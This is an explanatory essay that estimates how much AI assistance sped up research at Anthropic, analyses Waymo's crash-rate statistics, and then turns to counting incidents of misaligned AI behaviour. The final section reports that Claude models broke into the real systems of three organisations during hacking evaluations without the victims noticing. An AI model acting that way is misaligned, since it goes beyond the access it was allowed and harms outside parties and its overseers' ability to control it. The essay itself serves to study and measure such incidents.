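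Catching up is harder to dismiss. Todd reports that outsiders had estimated Mythos Preview's score on Epoch's public index and found it about on trend. A reader's comment on his post traces this to a chart by the technology writer Ramez Naam, who had converted Anthropic's internal scores to the public scale so that he could plot the model beside those from OpenAI and Google. Naam's chart therefore uses the same underlying scores as Anthropic's and changes only the comparison. Mythos Preview was well ahead of schedule for Anthropic but roughly on time for the industry. (Todd has heard that the converted score may even be slightly too high, because Anthropic anchored its scale to a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch did.)

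However, "catching up" describes the trend without explaining it. A company that gains on its rivals must be doing something faster or better than they are, and that could include using AI.

General skill is the hardest of the four to separate from AI help, because both could make progress accelerate for years. The best test is to look at tasks that don't require long stretches of independent work. If scores accelerate only on agentic tasks, general skill is a better explanation than faster research, which should raise scores on every kind of task. The one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration gave models five attempts and no outside tools, which fits the general skill explanation well. But AI-assisted research could produce the same pattern if a company aimed it at the agentic skills its customers pay for.

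### From productivity to progress

The productivity survey can at least be turned into a number. Anthropic puts the uplift (how many times more productive the model makes its staff) at about 4, and estimates that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40. Suppose that progress follows a power law:

progress multiplier = uplift^*a*

If 40^*a* = 2, then *a* = ln 2 ÷ ln 40 = 0.19. A fourfold uplift gives 4^0.19 = 1.3, so the company's staff would make progress about 30% faster than they would without AI.

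The 0.19 and the 1.3 are calculated from an assumed functional form. Anthropic hasn't published either number and says only that the multiplier is below 2. "Roughly" ten times is also imprecise. If the uplift needed for a doubling is anywhere between 20 and 80, the multiplier is between about 1.25 and 1.4.

The exponent matters a great deal:

| Exponent *a* | Progress from a fourfold uplift | Uplift needed to double progress |
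|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

With an exponent of 0.5, the fourfold uplift that staff reported would give exactly 2, Anthropic's threshold. So the claim that Mythos Preview falls short of a doubling depends on an exponent that nobody outside the company has seen.

Anthropic's reason for a low exponent is that promising ideas need testing at scale, which takes computers as well as people. Redwood Research agrees about computers but gives people more weight. It estimates that research effort goes up as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. It also treats only about two thirds of AI progress as the result of research, and the rest as the result of bigger training runs, which faster researchers don't change. With the amount of compute fixed:

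progress multiplier = 1/3 + 2/3 × uplift^0.55

A fourfold uplift then makes progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the speed of progress takes an uplift of 5.3. Redwood is very sceptical that doubling it could take an uplift of 40. Under its formula, an uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast, although Redwood doesn't trust the formula for changes that large.

The two organisations may be closer than this suggests. Redwood considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. At 0.3, a fourfold uplift gives a speedup of 1.34, and doubling the speed needs an uplift of 21. Matching Anthropic's figure of 40 would take an exponent of about 0.25, just outside Redwood's range.

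### How much of the bend could earlier models explain?

These conversions also provide a check on the bend that doesn't depend on the interviews. Readers discussing *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* on the forum LessWrong quoted an earlier Anthropic survey about Opus 4.6. Estimated gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a twofold uplift.

A twofold uplift raises the pace of progress by 14% with Anthropic's implied exponent, or by 31% with Redwood's formula. Mythos Preview arrived about five months ahead of schedule, but even at the 31% faster pace, six months of work would gain just under two months, and a full year would gain less than four. These estimates are generous because Anthropic's staff used models weaker than Opus 4.6 for most of that year.

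The readers also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that coding models gave perhaps a "15-20% total factor speed up", compared with about 5% six months earlier. On his figures, AI help would have added less than a month of progress over that half-year.

So Anthropic's April conclusion seems right even if we disregard the interviews. AI help probably contributed to the bend, but its effect was too small to be the main cause under any of these estimates.

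### Doubts about the fourfold figure

All of this takes the survey answers at face value, but METR does not. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they had in mind earlier findings that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up. An early look at some public output also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

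Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that the true uplift at Anthropic in April was about 1.55x. Under its formula, that uplift makes progress only 18% faster than it would be with no AI. If Redwood came to believe the fourfold figure, its median forecast for full automation of coding would shorten from four years away to about 1.3 years, mostly because it would conclude that today's models are more advanced than it had thought.

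Much of the disagreement may be about what "four times more productive" means. Redwood imagines a trade in which the company loses all its AI tools but everybody works four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Someone could honestly report a fourfold gain from AI even if the tools help them less than that trade would. Suppose an engineer used to make one chart a week by hand and now asks a model for ten. Making all ten by hand would take her far longer, but she didn't need the other nine.

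Hiring four times as many people wouldn't be equivalent either. Redwood expects it to achieve much less than speeding everyone up, because new people need coordinating and some work has to happen in sequence. Redwood complained that readers of the April system card had to guess which meaning Anthropic intended, though Anthropic gave more details of the survey in its next system card.

### What eight times as much code implies

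Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the uplift without relying on self-reported productivity. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this probably implies an uplift of more than 2 from coding tools alone.

He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In the simplest standard model, the uplift is the square root of the increase in code, so an eightfold increase gives an uplift of √8 ≈ 2.83.

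That model assumes a particular answer to how well code can substitute for other research work. To relax this, Kwa uses *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, and lets researchers move their time to wherever it does the most good. If AI makes coding *g* times as fast per hour, the uplift *U* and the increase in code *M* are:

*U* = (½*g*^(*σ*−1) + ½)^(1/(*σ*−1))

*M* = *g*^*σ* ÷ *U*^(*σ*−1)

Setting *M* to 8 gives:

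| Elasticity *σ* | Coding speed-up *g* | Time now spent coding | Uplift *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding, so an eightfold rise in output requires an enormous coding speed-up, which frees a lot of time for other work. When code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and a modest speed-up is enough for the same rise. The two effects nearly cancel when *M* is close to *e*², or 7.4, which Kwa calls a "fun mathematical coincidence".

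The model's weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI may write longer code for the same job. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks open-source developers could use AI for. The ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. If the true factor at Anthropic is 1.83, the middle of that range, there is 4.4 times as much useful code as before. Kwa also has a version of the model in which AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. That version gives an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66 before correcting for code length, and 1.84 to 2.08 after.

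Researchers may also be producing code they would never have bothered to write by hand, or writing it because it's fun. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, thinks these problems are serious enough that "the argument falls apart". If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it is nearly worthless, useful output has gone up about 2.7 times, and the square root of that is 1.6. After weighing the objections, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

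The GitHub data give another reason for doubt. Demirer and colleagues fitted an elasticity of 0.25 to the steps between writing code and releasing software. With that value, Kwa's model requires a coding speed-up of about 270 times, which nobody believes. The comparison is rough because the two models differ. But either research at Anthropic depends much less on scarce human effort than open-source software does, or the eightfold count includes a lot of code that isn't worth much.

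Kwa's method also applies to the period before Mythos Preview. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's code output per person was only 2.5 times the old level. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6, which Redwood's formula converts to a pace about 19% faster, close to the figure Amodei gave in February.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public competition shows more clearly who contributed what. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Because the hardware is fixed, extra chips can't explain a faster time. Every record comes with its code and a description of the idea.

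METR (2026) classified all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, with help from Claude Code. Together, the records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. The official history credits four of them jointly to an AI agent and a human, and all four were real improvements. One of the agents, Station, discovered that the software had been ignoring a setting for months.

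None of the agents' ideas counted as deep on METR's scale, which runs from shallow changes, such as adjusting a setting, to breakthroughs that other researchers adopt widely. Humans had produced one clear breakthrough, a training method called Muon that developers of much larger models later used. But shallow and moderate changes accounted for most of the overall speedup (about 21 of the 31 times). Ideas that people imported from elsewhere sped up training more than ideas they invented for the competition.

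Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. About a third of the records after the first 20 introduced an original idea. If agents did so at the same rate, four records in a row without one would happen about 20% of the time. METR points out that the human contributions around the same dates looked similar. METR also can't tell how many failed attempts preceded each success, or how much the human partners steered the agents.

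The speedrun had 82 records when METR next looked at it. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each 1% gain had taken people about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that didn't work. At that rate, the whole 33-fold speed-up took about 5,600 hours, or almost three years of full-time work for one person. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, but it is still a useful guide to scale, since a frontier AI company can put that many human hours into research in a few days.

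Agents have done better on a version of the contest that counts training steps and confines most changes to the optimiser, the part of the software that adjusts the model as it learns. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect let two agents work on it for two weeks in May. They did about 10,000 runs, and the better agent's method needed 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the human baseline. In a later experiment with newer models, Claude Fable 5 got from 3,290 steps to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to a human record of 2,600. These are the company's own tests, and optimising a small model against a clear score is the sort of research that suits agents best.

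### Where AI has changed the rate of discovery

If AI were greatly speeding up improvements to algorithms, some of the speed-up might be publicly visible. In August, METR looked for it in the histories of seven problems with long records of improvement, including the speedrun, the chess program Stockfish and a commercial optimisation package. It found no clear acceleration in any of them. Stockfish has gained around 50 points a year on a standard chess rating since 2013, and AI accounts for none of its recorded gains.

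The same exercise found sharp changes elsewhere. Maintainers of OpenSSL, the encryption software, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, at least 18 of which AI had found. Solutions to open mathematical problems have probably accelerated too. So AI can visibly change the trend in a public record, which makes the lack of such a change in the record for algorithms more informative.

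METR offers several explanations. People may be spending far more on AI to look for vulnerabilities than to speed up chess programs, or models may be better at finding vulnerabilities. AI companies also have good reason to keep new training methods secret, so the public record is least complete for the discoveries that matter here. A flat public trend is therefore some evidence against a general acceleration in algorithms, but it can't rule one out inside the companies. The companies' own reports probably overstate AI's contribution because, as METR (2026) notes, people tend to report its successes.

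### How strong is the feedback?

AI help matters more if it builds on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when better models would keep accelerating progress without any growth in staff or computers. They multiply three quantities:

loop strength = return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability

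Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for a 1% change in another. Successive rounds of improvement get larger and the acceleration sustains itself if the elasticity is above 1, but they get smaller if it is below 1.

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. (Algorithmic efficiency rises when training a model to the same capability takes less computing power.) They measure capability in points on Epoch's index, where a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The loop then reaches a strength of 1 if each extra point raises research productivity by about 15% (1% ÷ 0.065). They estimate from reported gains among AI engineers that the actual figure has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents.

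This puts the strength of the loop at about 0.6. If a company boosted its research effort by 10%, the resulting models would eventually add another 6%, then 3.6%, and so on towards a total of 25%. That is a lot of amplification, but each gain is smaller than the last, so growth would level off without some further boost from outside the loop. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop's strength has been rising.

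A loop strength below 1 doesn't answer Anthropic's question, because AI could double the pace of progress even while the loop is too weak to sustain itself, particularly if computing power keeps growing. AI could also cause a temporary speedup. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI improved that process until it needed no computing power, training efficiency would double and then stop rising.

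The calibration is fragile, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. If engineers overstate their gains, the 9% is too high. But one estimate they cite puts the growth of algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that in their formula raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the required figure from 15% to about 7%. So the required figure can be above or below 9% depending on which published estimate of this one input is used.

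Spending provides another way to estimate the effect of capability on research. Under this estimate's assumptions, the effect equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. For the effect to reach 15%, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running them. No company publishes that share.

### OpenAI's account

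OpenAI has published more than most about the steps in between. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

The 3.1 measures how long agents run, regardless of what they achieve, so adding it to 1 doesn't show that OpenAI has four times as much labour. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly.

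A less obvious measure, how often researchers ask other teams for technical help, may be better evidence. They were posting less often in one of the main channels for these requests, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions. More computing power wouldn't reduce the need for help, and nobody has a reason to inflate or deflate the number of posts, so the drop is fairly specific evidence that agents are solving problems that used to delay people. It is little evidence of how much time the agents save.

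OpenAI believes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it expects overall progress to lag behind these measures and gives no multiplier.

### Putting the numbers together

METR's October assessment found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of that increase AI could explain. The estimate starts from Amodei's figure of 5% for August 2025, because a bend in the trend reflects only the change in AI's contribution.

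| Uplift in 2026 | Conversion | Pace compared with no AI | Rise since August 2025 | Left for other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (Kwa's method with Rush's discounts) | Redwood's formula | 1.21 | 1.15 | 1.7 |
| 4 (Anthropic's survey) | Exponent of 0.19 | 1.30 | 1.24 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | Redwood's formula | 1.44 | 1.37 | 1.5 |
| 4 (Anthropic's survey) | Redwood's formula | 1.76 | 1.68 | 1.2 |

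In each row, the last two columns multiply to 2, apart from rounding. AI explains a substantial part of the doubling in most rows, but never all of it.

The estimate could easily be off in either direction. METR's interval for the change in pace runs from about 1.3 to 3. If the true figure is 1.3, Kwa's central estimate would more than explain the rise, so something else must have been slowing Anthropic down, which would be another case of masking. If it is 3, even the largest estimate of AI's contribution would leave a factor of 1.8 unexplained. The uplift figures also come from the first half of the year, and AI's contribution had probably grown by October because Anthropic's staff had better models by then.

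The two rows for the fourfold survey answer differ only in the conversion used, which moves the result from 1.24 to 1.68. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this range could easily be narrowed by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers and the same computers. An exponent of 0.19 implies an answer of about 14% more, and Redwood's formula implies about 31%. Doubling the number of researchers helps less than doubling their speed, so the true effect of faster researchers would be somewhat higher than the managers' answer.

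## Worked case: crash rates and the safety of driving systems

Driverless taxis share their streets with thousands of human drivers, whose crash rate gives a baseline for roughly what would have happened if people had driven the same miles. Anthropic has no such baseline for its research progress, because it can't observe itself working without AI. Crashes are also easier to count than research progress, and the cars log the miles they drive. This is probably why analysts have taken inference from late outcomes further for driving than for other uses of AI.

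Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The 82% figure depends on how Waymo estimated the number of crashes human drivers would have had.

### How many miles are enough?

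A car that has never killed anyone may simply not have driven far enough. Suppose deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is:

(1 − *r*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*rn*)

If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is about e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, an analyst needs this chance to be 5% or less. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *rn* has to be at least 3. So after *n* miles without a death, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works for any rare event.

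Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Using the unrounded 2.996 in place of 3:

2.996 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) = 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Ladkin (2025), in a mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that the RAND paper mentions neither of the two aerospace papers that made the same argument almost 25 years earlier.

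Even cars with half the human death rate would probably fail this test. They would be involved in 1.5 deaths on average over 275 million miles, so they would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without one. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and after two, to about 580 million.

Rates of more common outcomes can be tested with far less driving. Americans had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would have been enough evidence that a driving system's injury rate was at least as low.

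The rule of three helps interpret Waymo's figures by city. The company lists a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths in three places, because no such crashes occurred there.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Highest rate the data allow, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 30% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 84% |
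| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 158% |

In Los Angeles this is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, but in Atlanta they could be more dangerous and still have had no serious crash so far.

### Finding comparable human drivers

Waymo (2023) announced reductions of 85% in injury crashes and 57% in police-reported crashes over its first 7.1 million driverless miles. The revised paper, Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, put the reductions at 80% and 55%. The revision lowered the two estimates by 5 and 2 percentage points, much less than the gap of at least 25 points between the two outcomes.

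The human crash rates came from *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023). They divided police-reported crashes by official estimates of miles driven, for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates. They left out freeways, where Waymo had little experience.

Crash rates can only be compared if they count the same thing. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100. Waymo counts its own cars that crash, so the human figure must count vehicles too. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. Using the first figure would make a company's cars look almost twice as dangerous relative to human drivers as they really are.

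The choice of city matters more. After Waymo's adjustments, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates are 0.67 and 0.56, so its reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, even though its cars crash about equally often in both cities. The overall reduction therefore depends partly on where the company expands. If Waymo doubled its miles in Los Angeles, where the reduction is 65%, the overall reduction would fall from 82% to about 80% even if its cars drove no worse.

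Streets within a city differ as well. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, match the comparison to the places where Waymo drives. They divide the city into small areas and weight each by Waymo's mileage:

human benchmark = sum over areas of (share of Waymo's miles × human crash rate)

Suppose human drivers crash 8 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles downtown. Their average is 3.5 crashes per million miles. If Waymo drives three quarters of its miles downtown, the matched benchmark is 6.5, the rate human drivers would have with the same mix of miles. A Waymo rate of 3 would then be 54% below the matched benchmark but only 14% below the unmatched human average.

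In the real data, matching by place raised the human benchmark by 10–47% in San Francisco and 12–20% in Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix. In Los Angeles, the effect ranged from lowering it by 7% to raising it by 34%. If those adjustments still hold, then without matching, Waymo's current reduction would be 85–89% in San Francisco instead of 90%, and 53–68% in Los Angeles instead of 65%.

The Safety Impact page doesn't adjust for time of day, because its data on human mileage are annual averages. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, adds another source of mileage data. Matching by place, weekday and hour, Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles than human drivers would have had, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. That is 2.8 fewer per million miles, against 3.1 on the Safety Impact page. The two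 figures cover different periods and mixes of cities, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of matching by hour, but the reduction clearly remains after matching.

### Crashes that people don't report

Waymo must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, about any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury. In 41% of the collisions it reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile an hour. Human drivers rarely call the police about collisions that minor.

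NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If police records contain only the other 68%, the true injury-crash rate for human drivers is 1 ÷ 0.68 = 1.47 times the recorded rate, and Waymo raises its injury benchmark accordingly. The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary by location.

Waymo's page cites two figures for the share of property-damage-only crashes that go unreported, 60% in one answer and 69.7% in another. Correcting for underreporting would multiply the human rate for these crashes by 2.5 using the first figure and by 3.3 using the second. This discrepancy is a good reason to concentrate on injuries.

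The table gives the overall reduction in injury crashes under different choices. Only the first row is Waymo's own. The others apply the published figures to Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles, and some are plainly mistakes.

| Human comparison | Human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's benchmark | 3.77 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| Phoenix drivers used for every city | 1.95 | 66% |
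| Crashes counted instead of vehicles (at 1.8 vehicles per crash) | 2.09 | 68% |
| No correction, and crashes counted instead of vehicles | 1.42 | 53% |

The reduction remains large even with careless choices. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also down by 82%. This provides a further check because Waymo makes no correction for unreported crashes in this category.

Waymo's injury rate could also be lower because its cars often travel empty between passengers, leaving fewer people to injure. But their airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so empty seats can't explain the fall in airbag crashes. The outcome has to include airbags in every vehicle in the crash, however. Counting only those in Waymo's own cars would give a reduction of 95%, but it would be a weaker measure of harm to the people those cars hit.

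### Which crashes disappear

The reduction varies widely by type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a later paper from Kusano's team, introduced this breakdown at 56.7 million miles. The figures to June 2026 are:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
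| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes account for almost half of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and they have fallen least. This may be because Waymo's cars almost never hit the vehicle ahead but get hit from behind as often as human drivers do. Each two-car crash of this type has one striking car and one struck car, so human drivers would be struck in roughly 85 of the 169. Waymo's cars would then have about 85 front-to-rear crashes, close to the 88 they had. The table combines striking and struck vehicles, so this remains a guess.

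Waymo counts every crash its cars are involved in, whoever caused it, and says that fault is a legal matter. This count is a noisy measure of how well a car drives, because it includes crashes that no driver could have avoided. But counting only crashes where the car was at fault could miss a real defect. A car that brakes for no reason and is hit from behind may not be legally to blame.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car allegedly contributed, because police data on human drivers leave out such vehicles too. But if driverless cars were unusually prone to stopping where other drivers must swerve around them, the comparison would miss some of the resulting crashes.

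Insurance claims are a closer measure of fault, since liability insurance pays for harm the insured party is responsible for. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a comparison covering 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results as 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general.

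*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) checks the pattern another way, using federal reports from every company that files them. Without mileage data, it can't estimate crash rates, so it compares each crash type's share of the total. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes overall, they should make up a smaller share of those that remain. Its results are in the same direction as those of Kusano's team.

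A hidden confounder would have to be very strong to explain the overall result. Human drivers would be expected to have 5.6 times as many injury crashes as Waymo, which gives an E-value of 10.7. For front-to-rear crashes alone, the E-value is 3.3. Neither E-value accounts for errors in counting crashes or miles.

### Average drivers, sober drivers and newer cars

The benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some readers will feel that a machine should beat a sober, attentive person. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of its cars on the status quo, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

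This disagreement is about the target property, and both versions are reasonable. A city deciding whether to allow the cars should compare them with the drivers they would replace, while a careful driver deciding whether to ride in one should compare it with careful drivers. Careful drivers would be as safe as Waymo's cars only if their injury-crash rate were 82% below the average, and sobriety and attention alone seem unlikely to lower it that much.

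Newer cars explain little of the gap. In Swiss Re's data, the reductions against human drivers in the latest generation of vehicles were 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries, each only two points lower than against human drivers overall.

Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for a taxi service, but Waymo says no public data cover their crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) made a narrower comparison in San Francisco, using human-driven Uber trips and other ride-hailing data. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human benchmark, while the rate for Cruise, a rival driverless service, was significantly higher. The samples were small, at about one million driverless miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise, but the study shows that such a comparison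 can be unfavorable to a company.

All of these results apply only to the roads the cars use. Analysts object that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). None of its current cities gets much snow. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues) provides human benchmarks for freeways, but Waymo says it needs more freeway miles before it can make a statistical comparison.

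### Who did the counting

Waymo employees wrote the main studies. The five people who wrote the paper on matching by place all give Waymo addresses, and one of them, the company's director of safety research, also co-wrote the Swiss Re work. Waymo points out that journals have peer-reviewed its methods, that its crash counts come from mandatory federal reports, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations.

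Outsiders have done some of this. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* looked at the record up to the end of 2024, when Waymo had 13 airbag crashes over 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo itself estimated that human drivers would have had 78. Independent analysts also depend on what regulators collect. NHTSA dropped the zip code from its reporting form in June 2025 and restored it that September, which left a gap in the location data. The federal reports also omit mileage. Chen and Shladover could calculate rates because California's regulators collect mileage.

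Waymo could have produced this result by fraud only if it had hidden about 840 injury crashes from a federal agency or overstated its mileage more than fivefold. Judgements about the benchmark are a more realistic source of bias, since several of them, each defensible, could skew the result in the same direction. The downloadable data protect against this better than peer review does, because a sceptic can change the judgements and recalculate the result.

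### Too few deaths to compare

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but that doesn't settle whether its cars prevent deaths. The calculation requires a record with no deaths, and on its page Waymo doesn't separate fatal crashes from others with serious injuries. It had 3 crashes with serious injuries or worse where human drivers would have had 58. The company says it hasn't driven enough miles for a significant result on deaths alone. If its cars prevent 80% of deaths, it would need around 580 million miles, at the national death rate, to have a good chance of demonstrating this.

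In the meantime, Waymo relies on proxies. The best is the count of serious crashes, although it may be a little low because Waymo classes a case as unknown until it obtains the police report. The 95% interval around the observed count of 3 extends to 8.8. Even if 8.8 were the true long-run average over this distance, the reduction would still be 85%. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) gives human rates for the 50 most populous urban areas, which can be used for comparison once the mileage is sufficient.

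At Texas City, the injury rate was almost no guide to the risk of an explosion. Serious car crashes are a better guide to fatal ones because they have many of the same causes, such as speed and failing to give way. But the whole fleet runs similar software, so a fault in one update could affect thousands of cars in the same week, whereas the rule of three assumes that failures are independent. A long clean record is also little evidence that the latest update is free of faults. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls the RAND paper dated and warns that researchers have since found many limits to calculations of this kind.

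### Old software in the average

Waymo's totals include every driverless mile since the service began, under many versions of its software and several generations of hardware. Part of the record therefore describes versions no longer in use. Waymo replies that recent miles dominate because the fleet has grown so fast, and that splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part. The mileage figures support the first point well. The company had driven 170.7 million miles by December 2025, so 37% of the total comes from the first half of 2026.

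Subtracting one edition of the page from the next also isolates the newest quarter. Waymo's figures to March 2026 imply 156 injury crashes over 220.6 million miles, and the June edition implies 183 over 271.3 million. That leaves 27 crashes in 50.7 million miles for the quarter, or 0.53 per million, compared with an earlier average of 0.71. Human drivers would have had between 161 and 191 crashes over the quarter's miles, depending on which edition's benchmark is applied, so the reduction for the quarter is 83–86%.

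The recent cars therefore look at least as safe as the old ones, but they may not be safer, since the 95% interval for the quarter (0.35 to 0.78) includes the old average. The subtraction also assumes that Waymo did not reclassify older crashes between editions.

Pooling is more dangerous when a new version is worse. Waymo now drives about 3.9 million miles a week. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81% after four weeks, and readers would be unlikely to notice. An analyst who counted the new version's crashes separately would have a good chance of detecting the doubling in that time. For crashes with serious injuries, which have happened once every 90 million miles, detecting a doubling would take about four years.

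## Worked case: incident reports and misaligned behaviour

It is much harder to find out how often AI models act against their instructions than how often Waymo's cars crash. Waymo knows how many miles its cars have driven, and somebody nearly always notices a crash. But a model that breaks into a company's server may go unnoticed, and outsiders rarely know how many chances it had to do so.

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations while being tested on their hacking skills. The earliest break-ins happened in April. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed. If Anthropic hadn't searched its records, these break-ins might never have been included in any count of AI incidents.

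### What goes into a count

The number of incidents that the public hears about is a product of four things:

reported incidents = exposure × underlying rate × share detected × share reported

Exposure here is the number of runs, and the underlying rate is the number of incidents per run. The share detected is the proportion of incidents that somebody notices, and the share reported is the proportion of those that become public. An analyst who wants to learn about the model needs the underlying rate, but she sees only the number of public incidents, which is the product of all four quantities.

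Suppose reports of misconduct by a company's models triple in a year, from 10 to 30. Over the same year, use doubles from 1 million runs to 2 million, and better monitoring raises the share detected from 20% to 40%. The company publishes everything it detects. Then:

change in underlying rate = 3 ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.75

The rate has fallen by a quarter, from 50 incidents per million runs to 37.5. The number of incidents has risen from 50 to 75 because the number of runs doubled. That rise matters for total harm, but it isn't a sign that the models behave worse.

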